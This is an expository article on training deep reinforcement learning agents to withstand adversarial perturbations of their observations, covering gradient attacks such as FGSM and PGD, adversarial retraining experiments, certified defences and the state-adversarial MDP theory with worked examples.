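# Training Reinforcement Learning Agents to Withstand Perturbed Observations

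## Agents, observations and small perturbations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in a neural network, and researchers have used it to train agents that play video games from the screen image and make simulated robots walk. Such an agent relies entirely on its observations, which may be pixels, joint angles or a position reading, to know the state of the world. If an attacker or a faulty sensor changes those numbers slightly, the agent can choose a disastrous action even though nothing in the world has changed. Since 2017, researchers have tried to train agents that keep working under every such change up to a fixed size.

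*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. The reading is slightly off, so a route that would be safe from the reported position takes the car into a wall. An observation perturbation is an error of this kind, which changes what the agent observes but not the actual state of its environment. It can come from noise or from an attacker.

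Other research on robustness alters the dynamics, such as a robot's mass or the friction of the floor. The agent still sees the true state, but the same action has different consequences. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that a physical opponent is different again, because its actions change the true state of the world.

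### Decision processes, policies and values

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, R, p, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions. At each time step, the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$, the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward given by the function $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

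A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. The value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ only afterwards. The Bellman equation ties each action value to the next one,

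$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s',a') \,\right],$$

and this recursion is what makes values learnable from single steps of experience, since the agent need not wait for the end of an episode to correct its estimate.

In this model the agent acts on the state the world is really in. A perturbation splits the two: the agent draws its action from $\pi(a \mid \hat s)$, where $\hat s$ is the altered observation, and the world moves on from the true $s$. (The state-adversarial Markov decision process is the formal version of this split.)

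### DQN, PPO and DDPG

Nearly all the defences start from one of three learning algorithms. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. It takes the screen image as input and outputs an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for each possible action. In play, the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards the observed reward plus the discounted best estimate at the next step. It uses random samples of stored experience because successive frames are too similar to learn from in order. DQN beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three.

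*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, with the expectation given by a learned value function $V(s)$. It clips the objective so that once an update has changed an action's probability by more than, say, 20 percent in the favourable direction, further change brings no gain. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without any limit on the update. For continuous actions, the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution from which the agent samples.

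DQN cannot handle continuous actions such as motor torques, because it would have to search for the best action at every step. Dividing the torques into a few levels does not help much, since an arm with seven joints and three levels per joint already has 2,187 actions. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) solved this in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). One network, the actor, maps each state to a single action, and a second network, the critic, estimates $Q(s,a)$. Training uses the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to the action to adjust the actor's output in the direction that raises the estimate. Like DQN, DDPG learns from stored experience.

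### The test tasks

Two families of simulated tasks serve as benchmarks. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, into reinforcement learning problems. The agent receives a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward is usually the change in score, and an episode runs from reset to the end of the game. Mnih and colleagues' DQN shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and takes the last four frames together as input, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The game's state is stored in the console's 128 bytes of memory, which DQN never reads, so changing the pixels sent to the network does not itself change the game's state. Work on perturbed observations has mostly used a handful of simple games, above all Pong, where the score runs from −21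 to +21.

The other family is simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo. Hopper is a single leg, Walker2d a pair of legs, HalfCheetah a flat running animal, Ant a four-legged body and Humanoid a rough human figure. The agent receives a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and velocities, and sets the forces at the joints. Its reward comes mainly from moving forward, so it gets little if the robot falls over early and can end with a negative total reward if the robot runs backwards.

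For both families, researchers report the average reward per episode without an attack (the natural reward) and under a given attack (the attack reward). "Best attack" means the lowest reward over all the attacks they tried, so a high figure may reflect a robust agent or weak attacks. Results also vary by chance between training runs. In their 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each set-up, attacked all of them and reported the one with median robustness.

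### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could replace the observation with anything at all would make the problem hopeless, so the literature fixes a perturbation set $B(s)$, the observations the attacker may show when the true state is $s$. The usual choice is an $\ell_\infty$ ball:

$$B(s) = \{\hat s : \|\hat s - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a vector is its largest entry in absolute value. The condition thus lets the attacker change every coordinate at once, each by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Geometrically this "ball" is a box with $s$ at its centre. (Papers on DQN and PPO use the same letter for an exploration rate and for the clipping range, which have nothing to do with the budget.)

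On Atari, Zhang and colleagues scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and set $\epsilon = 1/255$, which is one step of brightness in an 8-bit image and too small for a player to notice. On MuJoCo, they applied the budget to normalised states. Each coordinate is typically rescaled by its own spread, so $\epsilon = 0.05$ allows an error of about a twentieth of the coordinate's usual variation. The table gives their budgets from the 2020 and 2021 papers, with the natural reward of an undefended agent (DQN for the games, PPO for the robots) for scale.

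| Task | Observation | Budget $\epsilon$ | Natural reward, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | pixels | 1/255 | 21 |
| Freeway | pixels | 1/255 | 34 |
| BankHeist | pixels | 1/255 | 1,308 |
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 0.075 | 3,167 |
| Walker2d | 17 numbers | 0.05 | 4,472 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 numbers | 0.15 | 7,117 |
| Ant | 111 numbers | 0.15 (PPO), 0.2 (DDPG) | 5,687 |
| Humanoid | 376 numbers | 0.075 | 5,271 |

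Budgets differ from task to task, and two papers by the same group even use different budgets on Ant. Attack rewards are comparable only at the same budget on the same task. Papers have used far larger budgets on a few small tasks, up to 1.5 on Reacher, a simulated arm, where the perturbations are hard to call small.

### Finding a harmful perturbation, and proving there is none

Knowing the size of the box does not tell the attacker which point in it does harm. The cheapest answer comes from image classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. The attacker computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the input and shifts every coordinate by the full budget in whichever direction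 raises the loss:

$$\hat x = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Their explanation for why so small a shift works is that many small changes add up. Suppose a single linear unit computes $w \cdot x$ over $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output changes by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. DQN's four stacked frames contain 28,224 numbers, so at $\epsilon = 1/255$ the output changes as much as if about 111 pixels of weight $m$ had switched from black to white. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so robustness to sensor noise is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

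FGSM takes one step and trusts that the network is roughly linear over the whole box. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_B$ moves any point outside the box to the nearest point inside it, which for an $\ell_\infty$ ball means clipping each coordinate. Attackers usually start from a random point in the box and may repeat the search from several. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has since become the standard test of a defence, and *Adversarial Robustness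 of Vision in Open Foundation Models* still described it that way in December 2025. However, the evidence for the conjecture came from classifiers and single images. An agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and the perturbation that most disturbs the current decision need not be the one that most reduces the total reward over the episode. Attacks designed for sequential decisions exploit this difference.

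A failed PGD attack also does not prove that the box contains no harmful point, since the search may have missed one. Convex relaxation instead computes lower and upper bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every input in the box. Linear layers are easy to bound, but the nonlinear units between them, such as the common unit that outputs $\max(0,z)$, are harder. Suppose the bounds so far place $z$ between −1 and 3. The method replaces the unit's curve with the triangle that encloses it, whose upper edge is the straight line from $(-1,0)$ to $(3,3)$. Bounds calculated over the triangle also hold for the curve, but they can be loose. At $z=0$ the unit outputs 0, while the triangle allows anything up to 0.75, and such errors build up from layer to layer.

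The bounds can certify a DQN agent's action. If the lower bound on the chosen action's value exceeds the upper bound on every other action's value, no attacker within the budget can change the choice. For undefended DQN agents on Pong, Freeway and BankHeist, Zhang and colleagues could certify none of the actions taken. Some of those actions may still have been robust, because loose bounds can also prevent certification. PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and relaxation gives an upper bound.

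### The first demonstration

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to attack trained agents in this way. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three learning algorithms: DQN, TRPO (the more complicated forerunner of PPO) and A3C (which runs many copies of the agent in parallel). For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies, kept up to three of the best and averaged the reward over ten episodes.

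FGSM needs a correct answer $y$, which a game doesn't provide. Huang and colleagues used the action the agent rated highest, assuming that a well-trained agent is usually right, so the attack pushes the agent away from its own first choice. DQN always takes its top-rated action, so a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the action, and the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore turned DQN's action values into smooth probabilities to compute the attack, but didn't change how the agent played.

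With a budget of only 0.001, the attack cut the reward by half or more in many cases. All three algorithms were vulnerable, and DQN tended to be the most vulnerable, particularly on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. That ranking rests on few policies (only one A3C policy for Seaquest was good enough to use), but the finding that all three are vulnerable does not depend on it. Attackers limited by the total change across the image, who could alter a few pixels a lot, did even more damage at a comparable budget. In one Pong example, the best perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

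An attacker could also lower the reward without access to the agent's own network, by computing perturbations on a separately trained policy for the same game. This often worked even when the two policies came from different algorithms, though the effect was weaker the less the attacker knew. Keeping a network's weights secret is therefore a poor defence on its own.

A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step. Rounding the attacked frame to 8 bits restores the original, so an attacker could deliver this perturbation only by writing directly into the network's input, not through a screen or camera. But FGSM is a weak attack, designed to be fast rather than optimal, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* stressed in 2016, so the losses Huang and colleagues measured are a lower bound on the possible damage. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked undefended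 DQN agents with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. On Pong the score fell from 21 to −21, the worst possible; on Freeway it fell from 34 to 0, and on BankHeist from 1,308 to 56.

Huang and colleagues tested no defences. They suggested detecting altered inputs at test time, and also adding perturbed examples to the training data as Goodfellow and colleagues had already done with image classifiers.

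## First attempts: retraining on attacked observations

To train an image classifier on perturbed examples, researchers alter a training image so that the classifier mislabels it, then train on the altered image with its correct label. A reinforcement learning agent has no such labels. In retraining, an attacker alters the observations while the agent plays, and the agent uses its ordinary learning algorithm to learn from the rewards which actions still work. Four groups tried versions of this in 2017. They differed in what they attacked, how often they attacked it, and, most of all, how they tested the result.

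### The experiments of 2017

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, started with an A3C agent that had mastered Pong. They continued training it while perturbing every frame, either with random noise or with FGSM at a budget of 0.001 or 0.005, until it played well again. A3C learns from fresh experience and has no replay buffer, the store of past experience used by DQN and DDPG, so no perturbed frame was reused later. They then froze the agent and attacked it with FGSM at budgets from 0.001 to 0.01. With enough noise or perturbation during retraining, the agent still played well under attack, even at budgets larger than the one it had trained on.

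Kos and Song called these results preliminary and warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still work. One of their figures gives some support for that warning. They shifted a single frame step by step along the FGSM direction and along a random direction perpendicular to it, and mapped which action the network chose at each point. The map was divided into small regions before retraining and looked even more fragmented afterwards. Those regions should have grown if retraining had made the agent insensitive to small changes.

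Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, treated the same procedure as an attack. Their attacker sat between the game and a DQN agent and could alter frames but not the score. Once the agent was close to its best play on Breakout or Pong, the attacker began altering each frame with a fixed probability, using FGSM with a perturbation size of 0.004, about one step of brightness. The altered frames went into the replay buffer, so DQN trained on them.

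When the attacker perturbed 20 or 40 percent of frames, the agent's reward fell and then recovered. At 80 or 100 percent, it did not recover within the experiment. Behzadan and Munir's explanation is that the buffer must hold enough perturbed frames for random samples to represent them properly. The recovered agents played almost as well as the original when there was no attack, and better when FGSM perturbed every frame. However, the test used the same attack and budget as the training.

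Also in 2017, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, moved to simulated robots: an inverted pendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They used TRPO, which like A3C has no replay buffer. Their perturbation follows the gradient of the squared size of the policy's average action $\mu_\theta(s)$,

$$\delta = \epsilon\, \nabla_s \|\mu_\theta(s)\|_2^2,$$

so that the agent applies larger forces and loses its balance. They kept the full gradient, where FGSM keeps only its sign, because the coordinates of a robot's state are different physical quantities and one step size does not suit them all. The share of attacked steps started at zero and rose every 200 training rounds. The agents needed this gradual start to converge.

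Mandlekar and colleagues defined three targets for the perturbation: the observation, the true state, and physical parameters such as mass and friction. They reported results only for the last two, leaving out the observation results for lack of space. They attacked at most 10 percent of steps when perturbing the true state and at most 50 percent when perturbing the parameters. They also trained 15 agents per set-up and showed only the best, because the outcomes varied so much. The paper therefore offers little evidence on perturbed observations, although the project's web page lists observation noise among the experiments.

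In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked observations at every step. They retrained already trained DDPG agents on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and Double DQN agents on two small control tasks. Double DQN is a variant of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate values. Their attack pushed the agent towards its worst action, whereas Huang and colleagues had pushed it away from its best. It sampled several perturbed observations along a gradient and kept the one that led to the action with the lowest estimated value in the true state. Both algorithms use a replay buffer, but the published pseudo-code doesn't specify whether the true or the perturbed observation was stored in it.

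The retrained agents earned more reward than ordinary ones across a wide range of cart masses, pole lengths and similar settings. Pattanaik and colleagues had set out to test this, and they did not report how the retrained agents performed under attacks on their observations. By the end of 2017, the published evidence for retraining as a defence against observation perturbations consisted of FGSM tests in two Atari games.

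### The re-test of 2020

Zhang and colleagues tried retraining again in 2020 as a baseline for their method. They trained DQN with half of all frames attacked, as Behzadan and Munir had done. They trained PPO and DDPG with a critic-based attack on half or all steps, which uses the agent's value estimates to find a harmful observation. They tested the game-playing agents against ten steps of PGD and the robot agents against five attacks, and the table shows results for the most damaging of the five. The attack budgets are the same as in the previous section.

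| Task (algorithm) | Plain: natural / attack | 50% attacked: natural / attack | 100% attacked: natural / attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (DQN) | 21.0 / −21.0 | 10.1 / −21.0 | not tried |
| Freeway (DQN) | 34.0 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | not tried |
| BankHeist (DQN) | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9.4 | not tried |
| Hopper (PPO) | 3,168 / 733 | 174 / 42 | 6.1 / 3.6 |
| Walker2d (PPO) | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | −113 / −115 |
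| Humanoid (PPO) | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 141 / 113 |

Retraining failed in different ways on the games and the robot tasks. The DQN agents learned to play, though less well than before, and did not become robust. On BankHeist, the retrained agent did even worse under attack than the undefended one. The PPO agents hardly learned to walk. The Walker2d agent scored −11 without an attack, which is too low for its reward under attack to be a useful measure of robustness.

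DDPG's results fell somewhere in between. With every step attacked in training, its natural reward on Hopper dropped from 3,302 to 973 and its attack reward from 606 to 24. With half the steps attacked, its attack reward fell on Hopper, Ant and the inverted pendulum. It rose slightly on Walker2d, from 790 to 837, but rewards there varied by more than 700 from episode to episode. The effect of this milder training on natural reward is unclear, because the reported natural rewards match those of plain DDPG to the last digit on all five tasks, which looks like a copying error.

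The Pong results differ sharply from those of 2017. Zhang and colleagues reported that Behzadan and Munir's method raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5, and against PGD none of that improvement remained. Part of the lost natural reward may come from the choice of 50 percent, since agents had recovered at 40 percent but not at 80 percent. In 2022, *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* was less critical, crediting the early defences with some robustness but finding no guarantee that they improve play under attack.

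### Why it failed

The simplest explanation is that the training attacks were too weak. FGSM finds one harmful point in the box, and an agent can learn to cope with that point while remaining vulnerable to others. In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) trained a DQN agent on frames perturbed by a one-step attack. At test time, the agent scored −5.8 on Pong against one attack step, −12.9 against four and −13.7 against fifty. The corresponding scores on BankHeist were 139, 45 and 42.

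The attack used to train the robots was also poorly aimed. It followed the gradient of the agent's learned value estimates, which are mostly wrong early in training, so the perturbation may do little more harm than noise. PPO adds another difficulty because it learns $V(s)$ and has no $Q(s,a)$. Zhang and colleagues' training attack therefore looked for the observation $\hat s$ with the lowest $V(\hat s)$. But $V(\hat s)$ is the value of really being in $\hat s$, whereas the damage comes from taking the action $\pi(\hat s)$ in the true state $s$. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to such attacks in the same paper. Their PPO baseline therefore tests retraining against a badly aimed attacker, and the agent might have learned more from a well-aimed one.

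Neither explanation accounts for the collapse in natural reward. A weak or misdirected attack should leave an agent unprepared, but it should not stop it from learning to walk. The learning process is a more likely cause. A classifier's correct label stays the same however the attacker changes the image, but DQN's target includes the network's own estimate at the next observation. If the attacker has perturbed that observation too, the resulting error enters the target and spreads back to earlier steps. The replay buffer also fills with perturbations aimed at older versions of the network. Finally, an agent that keeps falling because of the attack collects little experience of walking, which matters for PPO as much as for DQN.

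Zhang and colleagues observed that putting perturbed states into the buffer made training unstable. Fischer and colleagues observed that training the Q network on attacked inputs can stop it from learning the game. Neither group isolated the mechanism, but Fischer and colleagues developed a remedy.

### Keeping the attack out of the learning target

Their system, RS-DQN, divides the work between two networks. The Q network learns values in the usual way, from perturbed copies of nothing: its loss contains no defence at all. A second network, the student $S$, plays the game and learns by imitation to choose the action that the Q network rates highest. Only the student trains on perturbed observations. Its loss is

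$$L = \mathcal{H}\left(\sigma(S(\hat s)),\ \arg\max_a Q(s,a)\right),$$

where $\hat s$ is the perturbed observation, $\sigma$ turns the student's outputs into probabilities, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. The Q network sees the true $s$ and supplies the label, and the student has to give the same answer for $\hat s$. This turns the defence back into image classification, where training on perturbed examples was known to work.

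In the first of two versions, the student trained on perturbations from a single gradient step at a budget of 0.004. On Pong it scored 16.7 without an attack, 15.9 against four steps of PGD and 16.8 against fifty, while plain DQN fell from 20.2 to −21. On Freeway the student's score fell from 29.3 to 28.1 at fifty steps, while plain DQN's fell from 33 to 0. The BankHeist scores varied too much over the 15 test games to support a conclusion. The Pong and Freeway results suggest that weak training attacks were not the main problem, since one step was enough once the perturbation no longer reached the value estimates.

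Zhang and colleagues quoted scores from a harder variant, in which an attacker also interfered during training. On Pong, the agent scored 19.7 without an attack at test time and 18.1 with one. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that this attack used four steps of PGD, which is a weaker test than their own ten. Fischer and colleagues had also tested that variant with fifty steps, and it scored 18.7. Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN still did better on three of the four games that both groups tested.

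The second version replaced the attack with a certified method. It passed the whole box of possible observations through the student network as intervals and trained the network to prefer the same action everywhere in the box. The size of the box and the weight of this objective grew gradually during training. Fischer and colleagues could then prove that the student's action would stay the same under changes of 1.1 to 2.0 brightness steps on average, depending on the game, compared with practically zero for plain DQN. Scores barely changed in Freeway (32.5 against 33) but fell from 20.2 to 5.1 in Pong and from 9,407 to 5,167 in Road Runner.

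### Raising the budget in stages

All of these results concern changes of about one brightness step. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) aimed to make agents withstand much larger changes. They found that starting with a small $\epsilon$ and raising it step by step, as Mandlekar and colleagues had done with the frequency of attack, "works extremely poorly" for DQN.

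Their own procedure accounts for the randomness of each training run. At each budget they run adversarial training up to $K$ times, always starting from the best agent so far, and score every resulting agent under attack. The best one becomes the starting point for the next budget. If it already withstands some of the larger budgets, the procedure can skip them, which saves time and sometimes gives a more robust agent. With $K=1$, the procedure is the same as ordinary retraining if there is a single budget, and the same as the plan that failed if there are many. Picking the best of several runs makes it much less likely that one bad run will ruin every later stage.

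Wu and Vorobeychik also changed the loss, borrowing from RADIAL, a 2021 method that trains on computed bounds. For the action the agent took, the basic form of RADIAL compares the value under perturbation with a target calculated, as in RS-DQN, from the unperturbed next state. For every other action, it compares the value under perturbation with the network's own unperturbed estimate. They kept this distinction between actions but replaced the bounds with perturbations from FGSM, because the bounds become too loose to be useful at larger budgets.

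On Pong, the resulting agents played almost perfectly at budgets up to 25/255, a tenth of the full brightness range, while RADIAL's own DQN agent scored −17.7 at 5/255 under 30 steps of PGD. On BankHeist at 15/255, the staged agents scored about ten times as high as SA-DQN. At least on Atari, then, the 2020 failure was specific to the first form of retraining. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) still lists both training with active attacks and curriculum learning among the field's methods.

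Retraining alone does not explain this success, though, because the procedure needs a first agent that already withstands a small budget. Wu and Vorobeychik allow for getting that agent from another defence, such as RADIAL. Several runs per stage multiply the computation needed for training, and choosing among them by their score under attack favours agents that happen to resist that particular attack. Both remedies were also designed for DQN. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear way to extend imitation of the Q network's choices to continuous actions, and neither paper offers a remedy for PPO's collapse on the simulated robots.

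## The state-adversarial Markov decision process

None of the retraining experiments defined the best score an agent could achieve under attack. Without that definition, a Walker2d agent's fall could mean that it was poorly trained or that the attacker had left it no way to walk. Zhang and colleagues (2020) added an attacker to the Markov decision process to study how much reward a given policy still earns in the worst case and whether a best policy exists.

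### The model

A state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) is a tuple $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$ that adds $B$ to an ordinary Markov decision process. $B$ assigns each state $s$ a perturbation set $B(s)$. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that maps the true state $s$ to an observation $\nu(s)$ in $B(s)$. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment transitions from the true state $s$, so the adversary can influence the environment only through the agent's choice of action.

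Zhang and colleagues assumed that the adversary is stationary, deterministic and memoryless, so the same true state always produces the same false observation. They argued that most existing attacks fit this description, because a gradient attack on a frozen network depends only on the current input. The assumption does not weaken the attacker when the agent has no memory, even though it seems to favour the defender.

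### The worst case for a fixed policy

If both the policy and the adversary are fixed, they merge into a single policy that looks up its action probabilities under the wrong state. The value of each state then satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation:

$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s')\right].$$

The optimal adversary $\nu^*$ for a fixed policy is the one that makes this value as low as possible. To find it, Zhang and colleagues replaced the given observation with the worst one in the set:

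$$(\mathscr{L}\tilde V)(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, \tilde V(s')\right].$$

They proved that $\mathscr{L}$ is a contraction, which means that if two guesses at the values differ by at most $D$, they differ by at most $\gamma D$ after one application. Repeated applications, or sweeps, therefore converge to the true worst-case values from any starting guess. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 sweeps are enough to shrink the error to a hundredth of its original size. Each sweep tries every allowed observation in every state, which is easy for a toy problem but impossible for Atari, where the console's 128 bytes of memory allow $2^{1024}$ configurations.

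The proof rests on a change of viewpoint. To the attacker, a fixed agent is just part of the environment. The attacker's "action" is the observation $\hat s$ it shows, its reward is the negative of the agent's, and the next state follows the probabilities

$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s,a).$$

For a fixed agent policy, the attacker's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. A very low reward for choosing observations outside $B(s)$ keeps the attacker within the allowed set. With finitely many states and actions, such a process always has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is optimal from every state, so an attacker gains nothing from randomness or memory as long as the agent has no memory either. The attacker could learn its policy with a standard algorithm such as PPO, without access to the agent's network.

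### Three states and no best policy

The agent's side of the problem is less well behaved, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a world of three states, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, and two actions. One action keeps the agent in its current state, and the other moves it from $S_1$ to $S_2$, from $S_2$ to $S_3$ or from $S_3$ back to $S_1$. The agent earns 1 for leaving $S_1$, 1 for every step it stays in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and nothing otherwise. (The transition list in their appendix contradicts the values they report, which match the rules here.) The discount factor is 0.99, and in every state the attacker may show the agent any of the three states.

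Without an attacker, the best policy leaves $S_1$ and then stays in $S_2$ forever, earning 1 per step for a total value of 100. An attacker can reduce this value to 0 by showing the agent $S_2$ when it is in $S_1$, and $S_1$ when it is in any other state, so that it always takes the wrong action. Six of the eight deterministic policies take different actions in different states, and an attacker can reduce the value of each of them to 0. The table gives the worst-case values of the remaining two and of some other policies.

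| Policy | From $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Move on with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move on with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The first four rows are Zhang and colleagues' figures, and the last follows from the same equations. Tossing a coin beats always moving on in every state, and it beats always staying in $S_1$, so no deterministic policy is at least as good as the coin in all three states. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy always does as well as any random one. Randomness helps here because the attacker chooses the observation before the agent tosses its coin, and so cannot guarantee that the agent chooses wrongly. PPO can represent such a random policy, but DQN cannot.

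Even with random policies allowed, no policy is best from every state. A best policy would have to match the value of 100 that always staying earns in $S_2$ and $S_3$, so it could never move on from those states. But the attacker can show $S_1$ there, so the agent could never move on when it sees $S_1$ either. It would then stay in $S_1$ and earn nothing, while flipping a coin earns 50 from there.

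The attacker can always show the agent the same state, and the agent then moves on with the probability $q$ it assigns to that observation. A policy that uses different probabilities for different observations can therefore do no better in any state than one that uses a single $q$ throughout. The best $q$ is about 0.1 from $S_1$ but 0 from $S_2$ or $S_3$, so no policy is best from every state.

### Fixing where the agent starts

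The trade-off between states disappears if the designer assigns a weight to each starting state. If every episode in the example starts in $S_1$, the agent should move on with a probability of about 0.1. If all three starts are equally likely, the average value is $100\,(2-q)/3$, so always staying is best, with an average of 66.7.

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, made this the definition of a solution. They studied several agents at once, each with its own attacker, and found the same obstacle: what is best in one state can conflict with what is best in another. Their robust policy instead maximises the worst-case value averaged over the starting states,

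$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\left[\min_\nu \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0)\right],$$

and they proved that such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. Training already aims at something similar, since it maximises average reward over episodes that start from a fixed distribution. The missing best policy is thus less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds, and some restricted versions of the SA-MDP do have one. The result does mean that an agent robust from the usual starting positions may be a poor choice from unusual ones.

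### Why memory helps the agent

So far the agent has acted only on its latest observation. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues asked what the agent should do when it can adapt to a fixed adversary. Such an adversary works like a faulty sensor, showing observation $\hat s$ in state $s$ with a constant probability $\nu(\hat s \mid s)$. The agent then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which it sees only signals that depend on the true state. Its best action can depend on its belief, which is the probability it assigns to each state given everything it has seen and done. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) starts from the same reduction to a POMDP.

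A fixed attacker is harmless if each true state always produces its own distinct false observation, because the agent only has to learn new labels. Han and colleagues proved that the problem then reduces to an ordinary one. When several states can produce the same observation, the agent may need memory to tell them apart. For example, a car whose GPS reading fits two roads can rule out the one it could not have reached since the last reading, but only if it remembers that reading.

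However, a real attacker's best strategy changes with the agent's policy, whereas the signal probabilities of a POMDP are constant. Zhang and colleagues therefore described the SA-MDP as a POMDP in which the policy must cope with a set of possible sensors. Their 2020 paper left open whether a policy with memory could be best in every state.

Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, returned to the three-state example and proved that no single policy is best from every starting state, even with memory. An agent that knows it starts in $S_1$ can move on once and then stay forever, earning the full 100 whatever the attacker shows it. Without memory it could earn only 60.7. But an agent that starts in $S_2$ must stay from the beginning to earn 100, and the attacker can make both starts look the same, so no first action earns 100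 from both. Kaplowitz and colleagues also proved that a best policy with memory exists once the distribution of starting states is fixed, and that it forms one side of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

They computed approximate equilibria for a short version of Freeway with 12 decisions. From the game's default start, the agent could play perfectly by repeating a memorised sequence of actions, so the attacker could not affect it. They therefore used two equally likely starts with screens similar enough to be confused. The agent's value was 0.857 without an attacker. With an attacker, it was 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both did, so memory recovered about 60 percent of the loss. Giving the agent memory can also hurt it, because the attacker then has a reason to use memory too. In a small game they constructed, the agent's value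 fell from 0.25 to 0 when both sides had memory.

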